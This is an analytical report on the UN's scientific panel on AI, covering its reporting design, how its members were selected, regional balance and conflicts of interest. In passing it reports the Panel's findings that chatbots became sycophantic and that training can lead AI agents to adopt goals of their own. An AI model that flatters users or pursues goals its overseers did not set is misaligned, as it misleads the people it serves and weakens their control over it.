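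Governments ended up with roughly half of this plan, in that there are two assessments and they share several experts. But the UN Panel reports every year and scientists control its text, which is close to the design Pouget and colleagues advised against. They feared that a scientist-led process at the UN would dilute the content on risk and lose the political benefits of involving governments.

The fear of dilution looks misplaced so far, since the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control and some critics complain that it pays too much attention to catastrophic risk. The UN's 2027 review will make it easier to judge whether the Panel has lost political support by limiting governments' involvement.

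The paper also examines a closer precedent, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. Governments give that committee data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them, and it reports directly to the General Assembly. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, while AI changes quickly. The committee also avoids discussing the economic benefits of nuclear technology, whereas the UN Panel's mandate includes AI's economic opportunities.

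### Did the UN Panel explain its priorities?

A week after the *Preliminary Report* appeared, Tucker and colleagues objected that it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and said much less about the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They wrote that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity. They complained that the Panel had not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the Panel.

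The complaint about method is justified. The UN Panel wrote in its executive summary that it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it did not explain how it judged what was pressing, either there or in the account of its process. The main chapter presents eight findings, beginning with the speed of AI progress and ending with human rights, and readers cannot tell whether that order is a ranking.

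The complaint about content is only partly right. Of the eight findings, one concerns the small number of companies and countries that build frontier models, and two concern the unequal distribution of AI and of influence over it. Another covers human rights, including discrimination and the sexual abuse of children. Only one is mainly about AI agents and loss of control, although that danger also comes up elsewhere. But the Panel calls general-purpose AI the main topic of its report, and on the report's web page it gives the "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. A minister who reads only that page will come away thinking mostly about safeguards, even though the full report contains a good deal about inequality.

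Tucker and colleagues also asked why the Panel focused on the inadequacy of governance frameworks instead of building on existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act. The Panel did call existing instruments fragmented and insufficient, but it also wrote that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. That position is closer to the critics' view than they acknowledge.

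They were also unsure whether the UN Panel sets its own agenda. The Panel claims full discretion over the content in the report, and its FAQ says the experts can choose the subjects of their briefs. Yet the Panel also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". It has not explained how governments would set such tasks or whether it could refuse one.

The Panel's choice of briefs shows why a published procedure would help. In July the Panel named several possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but kept the freedom to add others. Neither of the two briefs announced since then was on the list. The September brief responded to the break-in at Hugging Face, and few people would blame the Panel for that change of plan. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* announced the other on 20 November. It concerns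 what countries need to benefit from AI, which is also a reasonable choice because the General Assembly stressed capacity-building in the resolution. But a child-safety campaigner who expected a brief in 2026 has no document that explains why this one came first.

### The definition of AI

Salvaggio compares the UN Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones to support the charge that it leaves out developers. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases and wrote of "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU restored "designed to operate" in its AI Act of 2024. The Panel left out that phrase and any mention of objectives.

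The comparison is accurate but incomplete. The UN Panel's text mentions people one sentence later, but as the source of the writing, images and code that models learn from, not as the models' builders. Elsewhere the Panel is often explicit about developers. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and says developers play a "decisive role" in decisions about safety.

Other passages fit Salvaggio's complaint well. In one, the Panel wrote that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy". It added in the same paragraph that people prefer answers that agree with them, but did not mention that developers used those preferences to train the chatbots.

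Salvaggio adds that the report's case studies use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. The report does tend to do this, since the Panel credits task-specific systems with most of the proven gains in health, science and agriculture. But the pattern has clear exceptions. The Panel describes a tutoring system built on generative AI that greatly improved pupils' results in practice sessions, and it blames recommendation algorithms for spreading divisive content.

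Salvaggio's explanation for the definition is weaker. Salvaggio links it to Bengio's concern with existential risk, arguing that this concern shifts attention from the people who make AI systems to what the systems might do. But the OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, before the UN Panel existed, so at least part of the change has another cause.

There is also a good reason not to restore the 2019 wording, in which people set every objective. The UN Panel concluded in its September brief that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, so that wording would not fit the systems that worry the Panel most. The Panel could still mention developers without claiming that they choose every goal, for instance by defining AI systems as machine systems that people design and train to turn inputs into outputs.

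The Panel does not appear to have replied publicly to either article. When it released the September brief, Bengio said the incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". That puts some of the responsibility on the people who train the agents, but he was not answering Salvaggio, and the definition has not changed.

### What a transparent panel would publish

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish how it selects priorities and reaches conclusions, along with meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submissions of evidence and its responses to expert feedback. They think the Panel has the power to do all of this without a new resolution. The usual objection, that experts speak less freely when outsiders can read what they said, is much stronger for some documents than for others.

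| Document | What outsiders could check | Likely effect on candour |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of procedure | Whether the panel followed the same steps for every finding | None |
| Scoping decisions, including rejected topics and the reasons | Whether the panel considered a missing subject | Small, if the panel gives its reasons as a group |
| Meeting summaries without names | Which points members disputed and how the text changed | Moderate, since readers may guess who held which view |
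| Full transcripts | Who argued for what | Large |
| Submissions from outside | Who tried to influence the report, and whether it reflects their evidence | Small for members, but companies may hold back confidential data |

There are serious arguments for letting the UN Panel meet in private. Its members have employers, funders and governments to think about. A researcher at a state university may hesitate to criticise a national AI company if officials will read the transcript. People also find it harder to abandon a position once they have defended it in public, and a panel needs its members to change their minds when the evidence is against them. If every meeting were on the record, frank discussion might move to private calls, and the official record would be of little use.

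The workshop behind the two-report proposal followed this reasoning and took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Pouget and colleagues published the conclusions under 24 names, with a note that the authors did not all agree with every point. Outsiders know who took part and what the workshop concluded, but not who argued for which position.

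A similar arrangement would suit the UN Panel. The need for candour is a good reason to withhold transcripts and names, but it doesn't justify withholding the rules of procedure or the list of topics the Panel considered. Even summaries without names carry some risk in a group of 40, because a reader who sees that "one member" defended Chinese open-weight models may suspect one of the two members from China. Publishing the summaries only after the report is out would protect the drafting from outside pressure, but it would do less to protect members whose employers might object to their views.

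After each plenary, the Panel could publish a page listing the topics it had considered, the ones it had dropped and why. That would answer most of the complaint about ranking without revealing any member's views. The Panel would not need to summarise all of its 60 or more online meetings.

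## Who sits on the panel and whom they represent

Formally, the UN Panel's members represent only themselves, but the rules for choosing them refer to region, nationality and level of development. Governments expect people from different places to know different things, and they find it easier to trust a group that includes someone from their part of the world. How well the 40 members meet these expectations depends on whether they are classified by nationality or by where they work, and on what they can do once appointed.

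### How the UN chose the 40 members

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to submit an online form and a CV of up to three pages, all in English. The call covered technical AI research, applied work in fields such as health and agriculture, and related subjects such as ethics, international law and AI's economic effects.

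The UN's open call let individuals apply directly. Would-be IPCC authors usually go through an office of their own government, which decides whom to nominate, as Tandon explained in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (2025). Some institutions seem to have added similar screening to the UN's process. UFAS, an Algerian university, asked its researchers in its *Call for Applications* to submit their files for a "national validation step" by 20 October, eleven days before the UN's deadline.

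The UN received more than 2,600 applications for the panel's 40 seats. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The UN Panel's *FAQ* says reviewers first assessed every candidate on expertise, and the final 40 then had to balance disciplines, regions, genders and levels of development, with "due consideration" for government nominees. Guterres announced the list on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted on it eight days later.

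The UN General Assembly set few hard limits on membership. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The resolution also calls for geographical and gender balance but sets no numerical targets. The June draft from the United Nations (2025) already capped members by nationality. Over the summer of 2025, negotiators added the affiliation cap and a requirement that the UN publish its selection criteria. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members on the Panel, the most the cap allows, so it may have affected who was chosen.

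The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The UN published the selection criteria and the final names, but it does not appear to have published much about how it got from one to the other. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 40 were government nominees or how the reviewers scored candidates. Naming the rejected applicants would be unfair to them, but the UN could publish totals by country, gender and type of nomination without embarrassing anyone.

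### The objections from the United States and Ukraine

The General Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote.

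The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" by the UN and urged the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday also reported her saying that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

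The complaint about overreach is the weaker one. The Panel has no power to regulate, so it cannot take authority over AI from anyone. The United States had also let the founding resolution pass in August 2025, though it was evidently willing to stand alone that day. It called a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

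The complaint about transparency is stronger, and the replies did not really answer it. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for fair inclusion in AI governance. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list and the diligence behind it, but did not explain how the UN had compared candidates. Britain voted in favour and urged the new members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The members do not appear to have done so.

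Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about one person, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. The representative cited Neznamov's close links with Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest, and said that Neznamov's roles included managing a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives a narrower title, managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, and adds that Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The UN's account of the meeting records no reply from Russia or the Secretary-General. A similar question about employers' interests applies to members who work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

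The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov without also withholding its support from the other 39. It still joined a statement by the European Union and other countries that welcomed the Panel. Separate votes would have let governments object to one person, but also let them punish a scientist for unwelcome findings or for their nationality.

Neither the UN's account nor Newsday's report gives a reason for Paraguay's vote. The 72 missing votes are hard to interpret too. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an article by a specialist who once worked at the UN's nuclear agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and suggests that absence often signals quiet dissatisfaction. A missing vote can also mean that a small mission had nobody available, or that the country had lost its vote by falling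 far behind on its UN dues.

### The Safety Report's government nominees

For the Safety Report, by contrast, governments and international organisations choose their own representatives on the Expert Advisory Panel. A government therefore knows that somebody it selected has seen the draft. But nobody balances the group as a whole, because each government chooses separately, and a country that nominates nobody has no seat.

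The United States is not on the 2026 edition's list, so it had no formal seat, though American officials may still have seen or commented on a draft. American researchers contribute to both assessments, although their government opposed the membership of one and has no listed representative in the other.

### Counting by nationality and by workplace

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups, mainly for elections. The table compares each group's share of seats on the UN Panel with its shares of member states and world population. It also counts the panel's members by the main workplace in their official biographies. Population shares are approximate.

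| Regional group | Members by nationality | Share of Panel | Share of UN member states | Share of world population | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 15 | 38% | 15% | 12% | 21 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 58% | 8 |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 19% | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% | 4% | 2 |
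| Location unclear | – | – | – | – | 4 |

The Western group includes Australia, Canada, Israel and, for elections, the United States. Türkiye takes part in both the Western and Asia-Pacific groups but counts as Western in UN elections. Counting its panel member under Asia-Pacific instead would change the first two totals to 14 and 11.

By nationality, only the Western group has more seats than it would get in proportion to either its number of states (six) or its population (about five). Africa's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the world's population but is smaller than its share of states. Asia-Pacific has far fewer than the 23 seats its population would give it. China and India have about 35% of the world's people, but the cap of two members per nationality limits them to four of the 40 seats, and they hold three. The cap alone does not explain the shortfall, because the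 group has more than 50 member states and could have filled 23 seats without exceeding it.

A defender of the list could propose a third measure, the location of AI research, which would give the United States and China far more seats and most countries none. The resolution calls for "balanced geographic representation" without specifying which measure to use, so a government can pick whichever one supports its complaint.

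Africa's representation changes most when members are counted by workplace instead of nationality. Of the eight members with African nationalities, only three clearly work on the continent, in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. Four others work at universities in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. The eighth runs a company whose location the biography does not give. The members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis also work at American universities.

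Workplace is also an imperfect measure. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Maria Ressa is listed under the Philippines in the table because she co-founded the news site Rappler there, but she also teaches at Columbia University in New York. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works in Kenya for Microsoft, a US company.

### Do two thirds of the members come from the Global North?

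The Envoy article makes the stronger claim that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold dual nationality linking them to it. On a panel of 40, that means at least 27 people.

The answer depends partly on which countries count as northern. Tandon, who analysed IPCC authorship for the website Carbon Brief, defined the North as North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The UN's list shows 17 members with a northern nationality under that definition, or 21 if Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Türkiye are also counted. For the claim to be true, at least ten more members would have to hold a northern passport that the list does not show under Tandon's definition, or at least six under the broader one.

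Some members have a second nationality, but the article does not identify them, so readers cannot check its figure. Ressa, for example, is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States. The Panel already has two other Americans, and the resolution does not specify how to count dual nationals towards the limit of two.

A looser version of the claim is nearly right. Six members with southern nationalities work at northern universities, so 23 members (58%) have a northern nationality or workplace. Adding Ressa, Tadesse and Bilal Mateen, who works for the American health organisation PATH, brings the total to 26 (65%). On these figures, the article's further claim that most members work for northern institutions or multinational technology companies is correct. The member list supports the article's central complaint, that the UN has included mobile individuals from the South more than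 southern institutions, much better than it supports the two-thirds figure.

The IPCC shows the same pattern. It has chosen more than 660 scientists for its next three main reports, and Tandon found that half were citizens of southern countries but only 42% worked at institutions there. By the same definition, 58% of the UN Panel's members are citizens of southern countries and at most 43% work in one. So the Panel looks more balanced than the IPCC by nationality and about the same by workplace.

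### From a seat to influence over the text

Researchers were already studying geographic representation in the 2000s. *Whose experts?* (Biermann 2006), a chapter in the main book from the Harvard-linked programme on environmental assessments, covers the topic. The IPCC, which has more than three decades of experience with the problem, considers geography when it selects authors so that, in words quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, "questions of importance to particular regions are not overlooked".

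The share of authors at institutions in the global South, 42%, is the highest for any set of IPCC assessment reports. Women make up 46% of the new authors, compared with fewer than one in ten in the first assessment of 1990. But Britain and the United States still supply the most authors, with 59 and 55 respectively. Africa has about 70, roughly a tenth of the total, while Europe has more than 200.

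Having a seat also does not guarantee much say over the text. Climate Home News' *World authority on climate change's lack of diversity reduces clout* reported on a study of 273 contributors to an IPCC report on cutting emissions, 43% of whom came from developing countries. Of the 20 people who did most to connect the contributors' co-authorship network, five were from the United States and five from Austria, home of a large research institute where many IPCC authors have worked. Well-connected authors know whose work to cite and whom to ask for help, though being central to the network does not mean they control a chapter.

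The IPCC tries to share control through rules that usually give each chapter two lead coordinators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. In practice the coordinator from the developed country has often led the work, helped by research assistants and better access to journals. The UN Panel's rule on co-chairs applies the same idea, but Ressa's influence as the co-chair from a developing country depends on powers that the resolution does not define.

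Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, looked for national influence on the summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. They matched 3,646 of the 4,954 government comments on the draft summary to the authors responsible for the relevant passage and checked whether the text changed. The predicted chance that the authors would take up a comment was 43% when their team included no academics from the commenting government's country, and 63% when such academics made up about a third of the team.

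Direct pressure from governments does not seem to explain the gap, since authors who worked outside research, including in ministries, showed no clear favouritism. Crippa and Bayer think academics have career reasons to please their home governments, which fund research and make prestigious appointments.

Crippa and Bayer's own experiment complicates this account. They showed IPCC authors six invented comments and randomly varied which government was named as the sender of each. The authors were no more likely to accept a comment from their own government. Crippa and Bayer suggest that favouritism disappeared because each choice was visibly one person's own and the authors had no full report to justify it with. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that a country with many experts on a subject may send better comments on it, and authors may accept them because they are better. The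 statistical controls account for countries that send better comments in general and for passages that are easier to change, but not for a country that is especially good on one topic.

If the career explanation is right, it has a bearing on how the UN Panel counts its members. Crippa and Bayer defined nationality by where authors work, because their funding and promotions come from there, so a Senegalese professor at Princeton counts as American. Governments do not formally review the Panel's drafts, so the route of influence that Crippa and Bayer studied is mostly closed, but members still depend on employers and funders in the countries where they work.

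### What members know about their regions

A panel member can bring a region's evidence into a report only if that evidence exists and the member knows it. One member, Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria, co-founded Masakhane, a network that develops language technology for African languages. Another, Leslie Teo in Singapore, leads work on a language model for South-East Asia. Either could probably spot when a claim about users in general is true only of English speakers.

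No member can know a whole region. The Panel has no member from Central Asia or the Pacific islands, its one Caribbean member works in Missouri, and its two members from French-speaking West Africa both work abroad. Forty people could not cover 193 countries under any selection rule, so the choice of outside experts matters as much as the choice of members.

Members also have to work with the gaps in existing research. The Intercept (2022) reported that financial and cultural barriers had left the literature on climate change dominated by researchers from wealthier countries. AI research has a similar imbalance, which is worse where the evidence is not in English. If nobody has studied how automated lending affects market traders in Kampala, a Ugandan member can tell the Panel that the question is open, and perhaps that the traders are worried about it. She cannot supply the missing study,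 but she might stop the Panel from applying a finding from Ohio to Uganda. The report's evidence will stay lopsided until somebody pays for research outside the wealthier countries.

### Disciplines and viewpoints

The members vary more by region than by profession. About three-quarters of their biographies describe careers mainly in computer science or AI. The others include a journalist, a philosopher, a physician, a former chief economist of an investment fund, two physicists and a researcher on children's rights online. None of the biographies describes a lawyer, a labour economist or a specialist in education, although the *Preliminary Report* covers human rights, jobs and schools. The biographies are only a few sentences long and may leave things out. Still, the open call invited people from a much wider range of fields than the final list suggests.

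The panel's mix of disciplines matters because disciplines differ in what they accept as good evidence. A computer scientist may be impressed by a model's score on a test of medical knowledge, while a physician would ask whether patients recovered. With one physician among 40 members, the panel may overlook that question if the physician isn't in the relevant working group.

Viewpoints are harder to count. IPCC selection rules call for a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views. The resolution on the UN Panel calls for "an interdisciplinary perspective", which doesn't guarantee a range of views, because a philosopher and an engineer can agree completely about how dangerous AI is. Nor can we tell from someone's nationality whether they expect humans to lose control of AI. The Panel could ask its members a few such questions anonymously and publish the spread of answers, which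 would show whether its "broad consensus" includes people who started with very different views.

### Do quotas cost expertise?

Some scientists object to geographic balance because a seat reserved for a region might not go to the best available expert. A few of the IPCC's own authors have complained that colleagues chosen for balance could contribute little. This objection is serious for a panel that has to judge technical claims about frontier models, because a member who cannot follow the argument will either stay silent or defer to someone who can. The report then reflects the judgment of fewer people than its list of members suggests.

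Local knowledge is a form of expertise for questions such as whether a diagnostic tool will work in Ugandan clinics, where it helps to know how the clinics keep records. This is much less true of technical questions about frontier models. A panel also needs a range of skills more than it needs the 40 highest-scoring candidates. If it already has four machine learning theorists, a fifth will probably add less than a first specialist in African languages, even if the theorist has published more.

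The UN probably sacrificed little technical expertise to meet its regional criteria. With 65 applicants for each seat, reviewers could meet them without accepting weak candidates. Although the panel was capped at two American nationals, at least seven members work in the United States. But the UN could keep this expertise partly because researchers who had moved to leading northern universities could satisfy the nationality rule, and some of them may have less current knowledge of their home countries than the rule's supporters hoped. Considering workplace as well as nationality would bring in more local knowledge, but it would also make the trade-off with technical skill harder.

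The European Commission (2025) set a minimum of one and a maximum of three nationals from each participating country for the EU's own AI panel, but only where a qualified candidate exists and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Putting expertise ahead of nationality is sensible, but the UN could not copy the minimum because its panel has 40 seats for 193 countries. The EU panel has 60 seats for about 30 countries, according to the Commission's announcement.

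### Unpaid work, travel and language

The UN Panel does not pay its members. The EU panel pays its experts and reimburses their travel and living costs, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*. Unpaid work is easier for a professor whose university reduces their teaching and provides an assistant than for one who takes consulting jobs to supplement a low salary. It is also easier for people whose employers see an advantage in having someone on the Panel, which is more likely at a large company than at a small charity.

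The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel by participants from developing countries, but contributions are voluntary. Neither the resolution nor the open call mentions visas. Members with African or South Asian passports generally need a visa for meetings in Europe or New York, so meetings called at short notice are harder for them to attend.

The Panel did most of its early work online, which saves money but makes it harder for some members to take part. A call at 10 in the morning in Montréal begins at 11 at night in Tokyo and at midnight in eastern Australia. When the IPCC moved its author meetings online during the pandemic, poor connections cut off some authors in developing countries. The UN Panel could at least rotate its call times and publish attendance by region.

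Language affects both who applies and who speaks. The UN accepted applications only in English, although it has six official languages. IPCC authors who are less fluent in English have found it hard to interrupt when a discussion speeds up, and less fluent members of a panel that has to settle its wording quickly will likely have the same difficulty. Circulating proposed changes in writing a day before each meeting would give them time to prepare objections, but it would slow the drafting.

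## Independence from companies, governments and funders

A panel member who attends every meeting and speaks fluent English may still hold back because of an employer, a funder or a government at home. This can happen without anyone giving an order, since an expert worried about a grant can soften a sentence without noticing. Even unproven claims of such influence can damage a report. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for expert panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

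A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that could bias an expert's judgement or might reasonably appear to. While governments were negotiating the UN Panel, a draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts. The UN General Assembly's final text requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's service. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations or set out what should happen when one reveals a conflict.

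In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues complained that the *Preliminary Report* contained no declarations from individual members. The Panel does not appear to have published any since, and in September the United Nations' page on the members still had only short biographies.

### Employers

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, as Oweke noted in the Council on Foreign Relations article. The firms are Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The official biographies show four more members with company posts, at Russia's Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and two smaller businesses. Together, these eight members make up a fifth of the Panel. Two others co-founded AI companies, and it is unclear from their biographies whether they still own shares.

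An employee has reason to resist findings that could bring stricter regulation of their employer's products. Employees can also be biased against competitors. Someone whose company sells access to its models might welcome a warning about models that anyone can download, while someone whose company gives its models away might try to weaken it. Oweke adds that some large firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

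The most direct safeguard is a rule on who may serve. The General Assembly did not exclude company employees. Its cap of two members per organisation limits any one company's influence but not the industry's, since twenty companies could in principle have filled all 40 seats.

When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, the European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest and kept members' employers out of its internal discussions. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record, Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. She also said that members raise concerns about undue influence openly with one another. These measures make it harder for a company to read a draft, but they do much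 less about a company's employee helping to write one. Outsiders also cannot check how well the measures work.

### Research funding

Professors can depend on companies too. Oweke writes that industry money pushes AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel assessing that research would inherit the imbalance even if its members were honest.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies had spent years investing in think tanks and academia, so the European Commission could not hope to "actively manage" conflicts of interest on its own panel. ICCL concluded that people with conflicts should be excluded. But if company money has spread as far through universities as ICCL believes, banning company employees would leave much of the problem in place.

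A more practical safeguard is to require members to declare their grants and bar them from judging their own work or their funders'. According to an IPCC background paper (2018), the InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures, similarly advised considering whether authors would be reviewing their own work or that of their immediate employer. The council also suggested distinguishing a conflict of interest from a strong point of view. For example, a researcher who has argued for years that humans could lose control of AI has a strong view, which becomes a conflict of interest if the panel's conclusion could also affect the researcher's funding or position.

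*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the roles of Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. LawZero won a British government grant of up to £697,756 from a research programme whose advisory board includes Bengio. A minister told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared or whether any had stepped aside. The government also awarded Bengio's institute, Mila, a £720,000 contract, without competition, for staff to work on the Safety Report. Officials assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, as the law requires, but a minister did not agree to publish the assessment.

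Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. The grant went to LawZero, not to him personally. Kahl is concerned that each institution examines only its own decision, and none has shown that it considers one person's roles together. A finding that loss of control is a serious danger makes LawZero's research look more necessary. But almost any expert's work looks more necessary when the problem they study is found to be serious, so excluding all such people would leave a panel with little expertise. Putting someone with no stake in the subject in charge of the final wording would sacrifice much less expertise.

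### Donors

The UN Panel has no dedicated budget. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. In the *Preliminary Report*, the UN Panel thanked four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation created by the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not disclose the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was money and how much was help in kind. Readers therefore cannot tell what share each donor provided.

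Donors can influence an assessment without asking for a particular finding, for example by paying for a brief on a subject they like and declining to pay for another. A panel that needs money next year may also avoid offending this year's donors. At the June briefing, Bengio praised the Panel's April meeting in Madrid and asked governments to help fund more meetings like it. Spain hosted the meeting and was also a donor, but the Panel does not appear to have disclosed what the Spanish contribution paid for.

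The Omidyar money raises a different problem, because the *Preliminary Report* discusses a model made by Anthropic, in which the Omidyar Network has reportedly bought shares. The Network announced the purchase in 2024, according to a disclosure by *The Guardian* quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after *Byline Times*, a British news site, investigated the Panel's links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Panel does not appear to have published what those conflicts were or how it handled them.

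Such a donor's influence is hard to predict. A shareholder in Anthropic might want praise for its models, or might prefer strict safety rules that would burden its competitors more. Donors with no stake in AI are also scarce. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, has also received Omidyar money, which it disclosed below the article.

Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced funding in place of earmarked national donations. Pooling stops donors from choosing which briefs their money pays for. It would help less if one donor supplied most of the money, since that donor could still influence the Panel by threatening to withdraw. A cap on each donor's share would address this, but only if the Panel could find more donors. Paying for the Panel from the UN's regular budget would remove the need for donors, but it would also let governments cut the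 budget after a report they disliked, unless they committed the money several years ahead.

### The secretariat

A secretariat can shape a report without writing its findings, for example by drawing up agendas, summarising discussions and deciding which draft members see first. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, has its own policy aims. Because it promotes digital cooperation through the UN, it might prefer a report that describes AI governance as fragmented and in need of coordination.

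Governments anticipated something like this. Oweke writes that they did not want to give the secretariat to that office and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. He describes these agencies as competing for mandates and shrinking donor funding. The Panel's secretariat does include staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, and the UN Panel's *FAQ* says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

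The three drafting staff come from the United Nations University and answer to the Panel on content, but they must share what they produce and follow the secretariat's coordination requirements. The digital office also supplies the Panel's fundraising and communications staff, so the same office helps to raise money, organise the work and publicise the results.

The ITU has competing interests too. In July 2026 Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the agency was convening an AI for Good Global Commission with several technology executives. One co-chair is Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and the company's chief scientist sits on the UN Panel. The commission is separate from the Panel, and there is no sign that it has influenced the Panel's text. But because the ITU wants the executives to cooperate with its commission, it has a reason not to annoy them through the Panel.

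Tucker and colleagues want a "clear firewall" between the scientific work and the secretariat. An entirely separate secretariat would offer the most protection, but the Panel would have to pay for it and might lose the UN's translators, meeting rooms and contacts with governments. A cheaper option would be to make everyone who handles a draft answer only to the Panel on content, as the three drafters do, and to publish what the nine rapporteurs from UN bodies are allowed to do.

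These staff should also declare their interests to the Panel. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2024) covers the professional staff of its technical support units as well as its leaders, authors and review editors, but the General Assembly's disclosure rule mentions only candidates and members. The Safety Report has a similar problem, because a British government institute helps to run its secretariat and other governments use the report.

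### Home governments

Every member of the UN Panel has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Their status as UN "experts on mission" requires this promise and also subjects them to rules on conduct. If a ministry sent a member its preferred wording, the member would have to refuse it.

The promise does not help when a member already knows what the ministry wants. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency. People in such posts understand how governments use evidence, which is valuable in a report written for governments. But they may find it hard to judge policies that they helped design or that their employer supports.

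One safeguard would be to bar members from leading the assessment of their own government's policies. Another would be to mix nationalities in each working group, which Crippa and Bayer's findings on IPCC authors tentatively support to some degree. Neither measure would help if governments could change the text after the experts had finished.

### How other bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare the UN Panel with the European Medicines Agency, the World Health Organization and the IPCC, all of which collect declarations of interest. The EU's scientific panel on AI is a fourth model.

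| Body | What outsiders learn | What happens to a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration, in a searchable database | The agency can limit the expert's role or exclude them |
| World Health Organization | Members' interests, before a meeting or report | Disclosure comes early enough for others to object |
| IPCC | Little, because the forms are confidential | A standing committee reviews it |
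| EU scientific panel on AI | Each expert's declaration, which also covers close family | A job or contract with an AI provider rules an expert out, and the EU's AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules |
| UN Panel | Short biographies | The resolution sets no procedure |

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, has the most developed system for managing conflicts of interest. It put its experts' declarations of interests online in September 2011, according to WiredGov's *European Medicines Agency tightens conflicts-of-interests policies with immediate effect*. Its latest policy (European Medicines Agency, 2024), in force since May 2025, applies a three-year cooling-off period to people who have worked for a drug company, advised one or run clinical trials. When a committee member plans to join a drug company, the agency immediately stops them from evaluating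 medicines and may recheck their earlier reviews, as Applied Clinical Trials reported.

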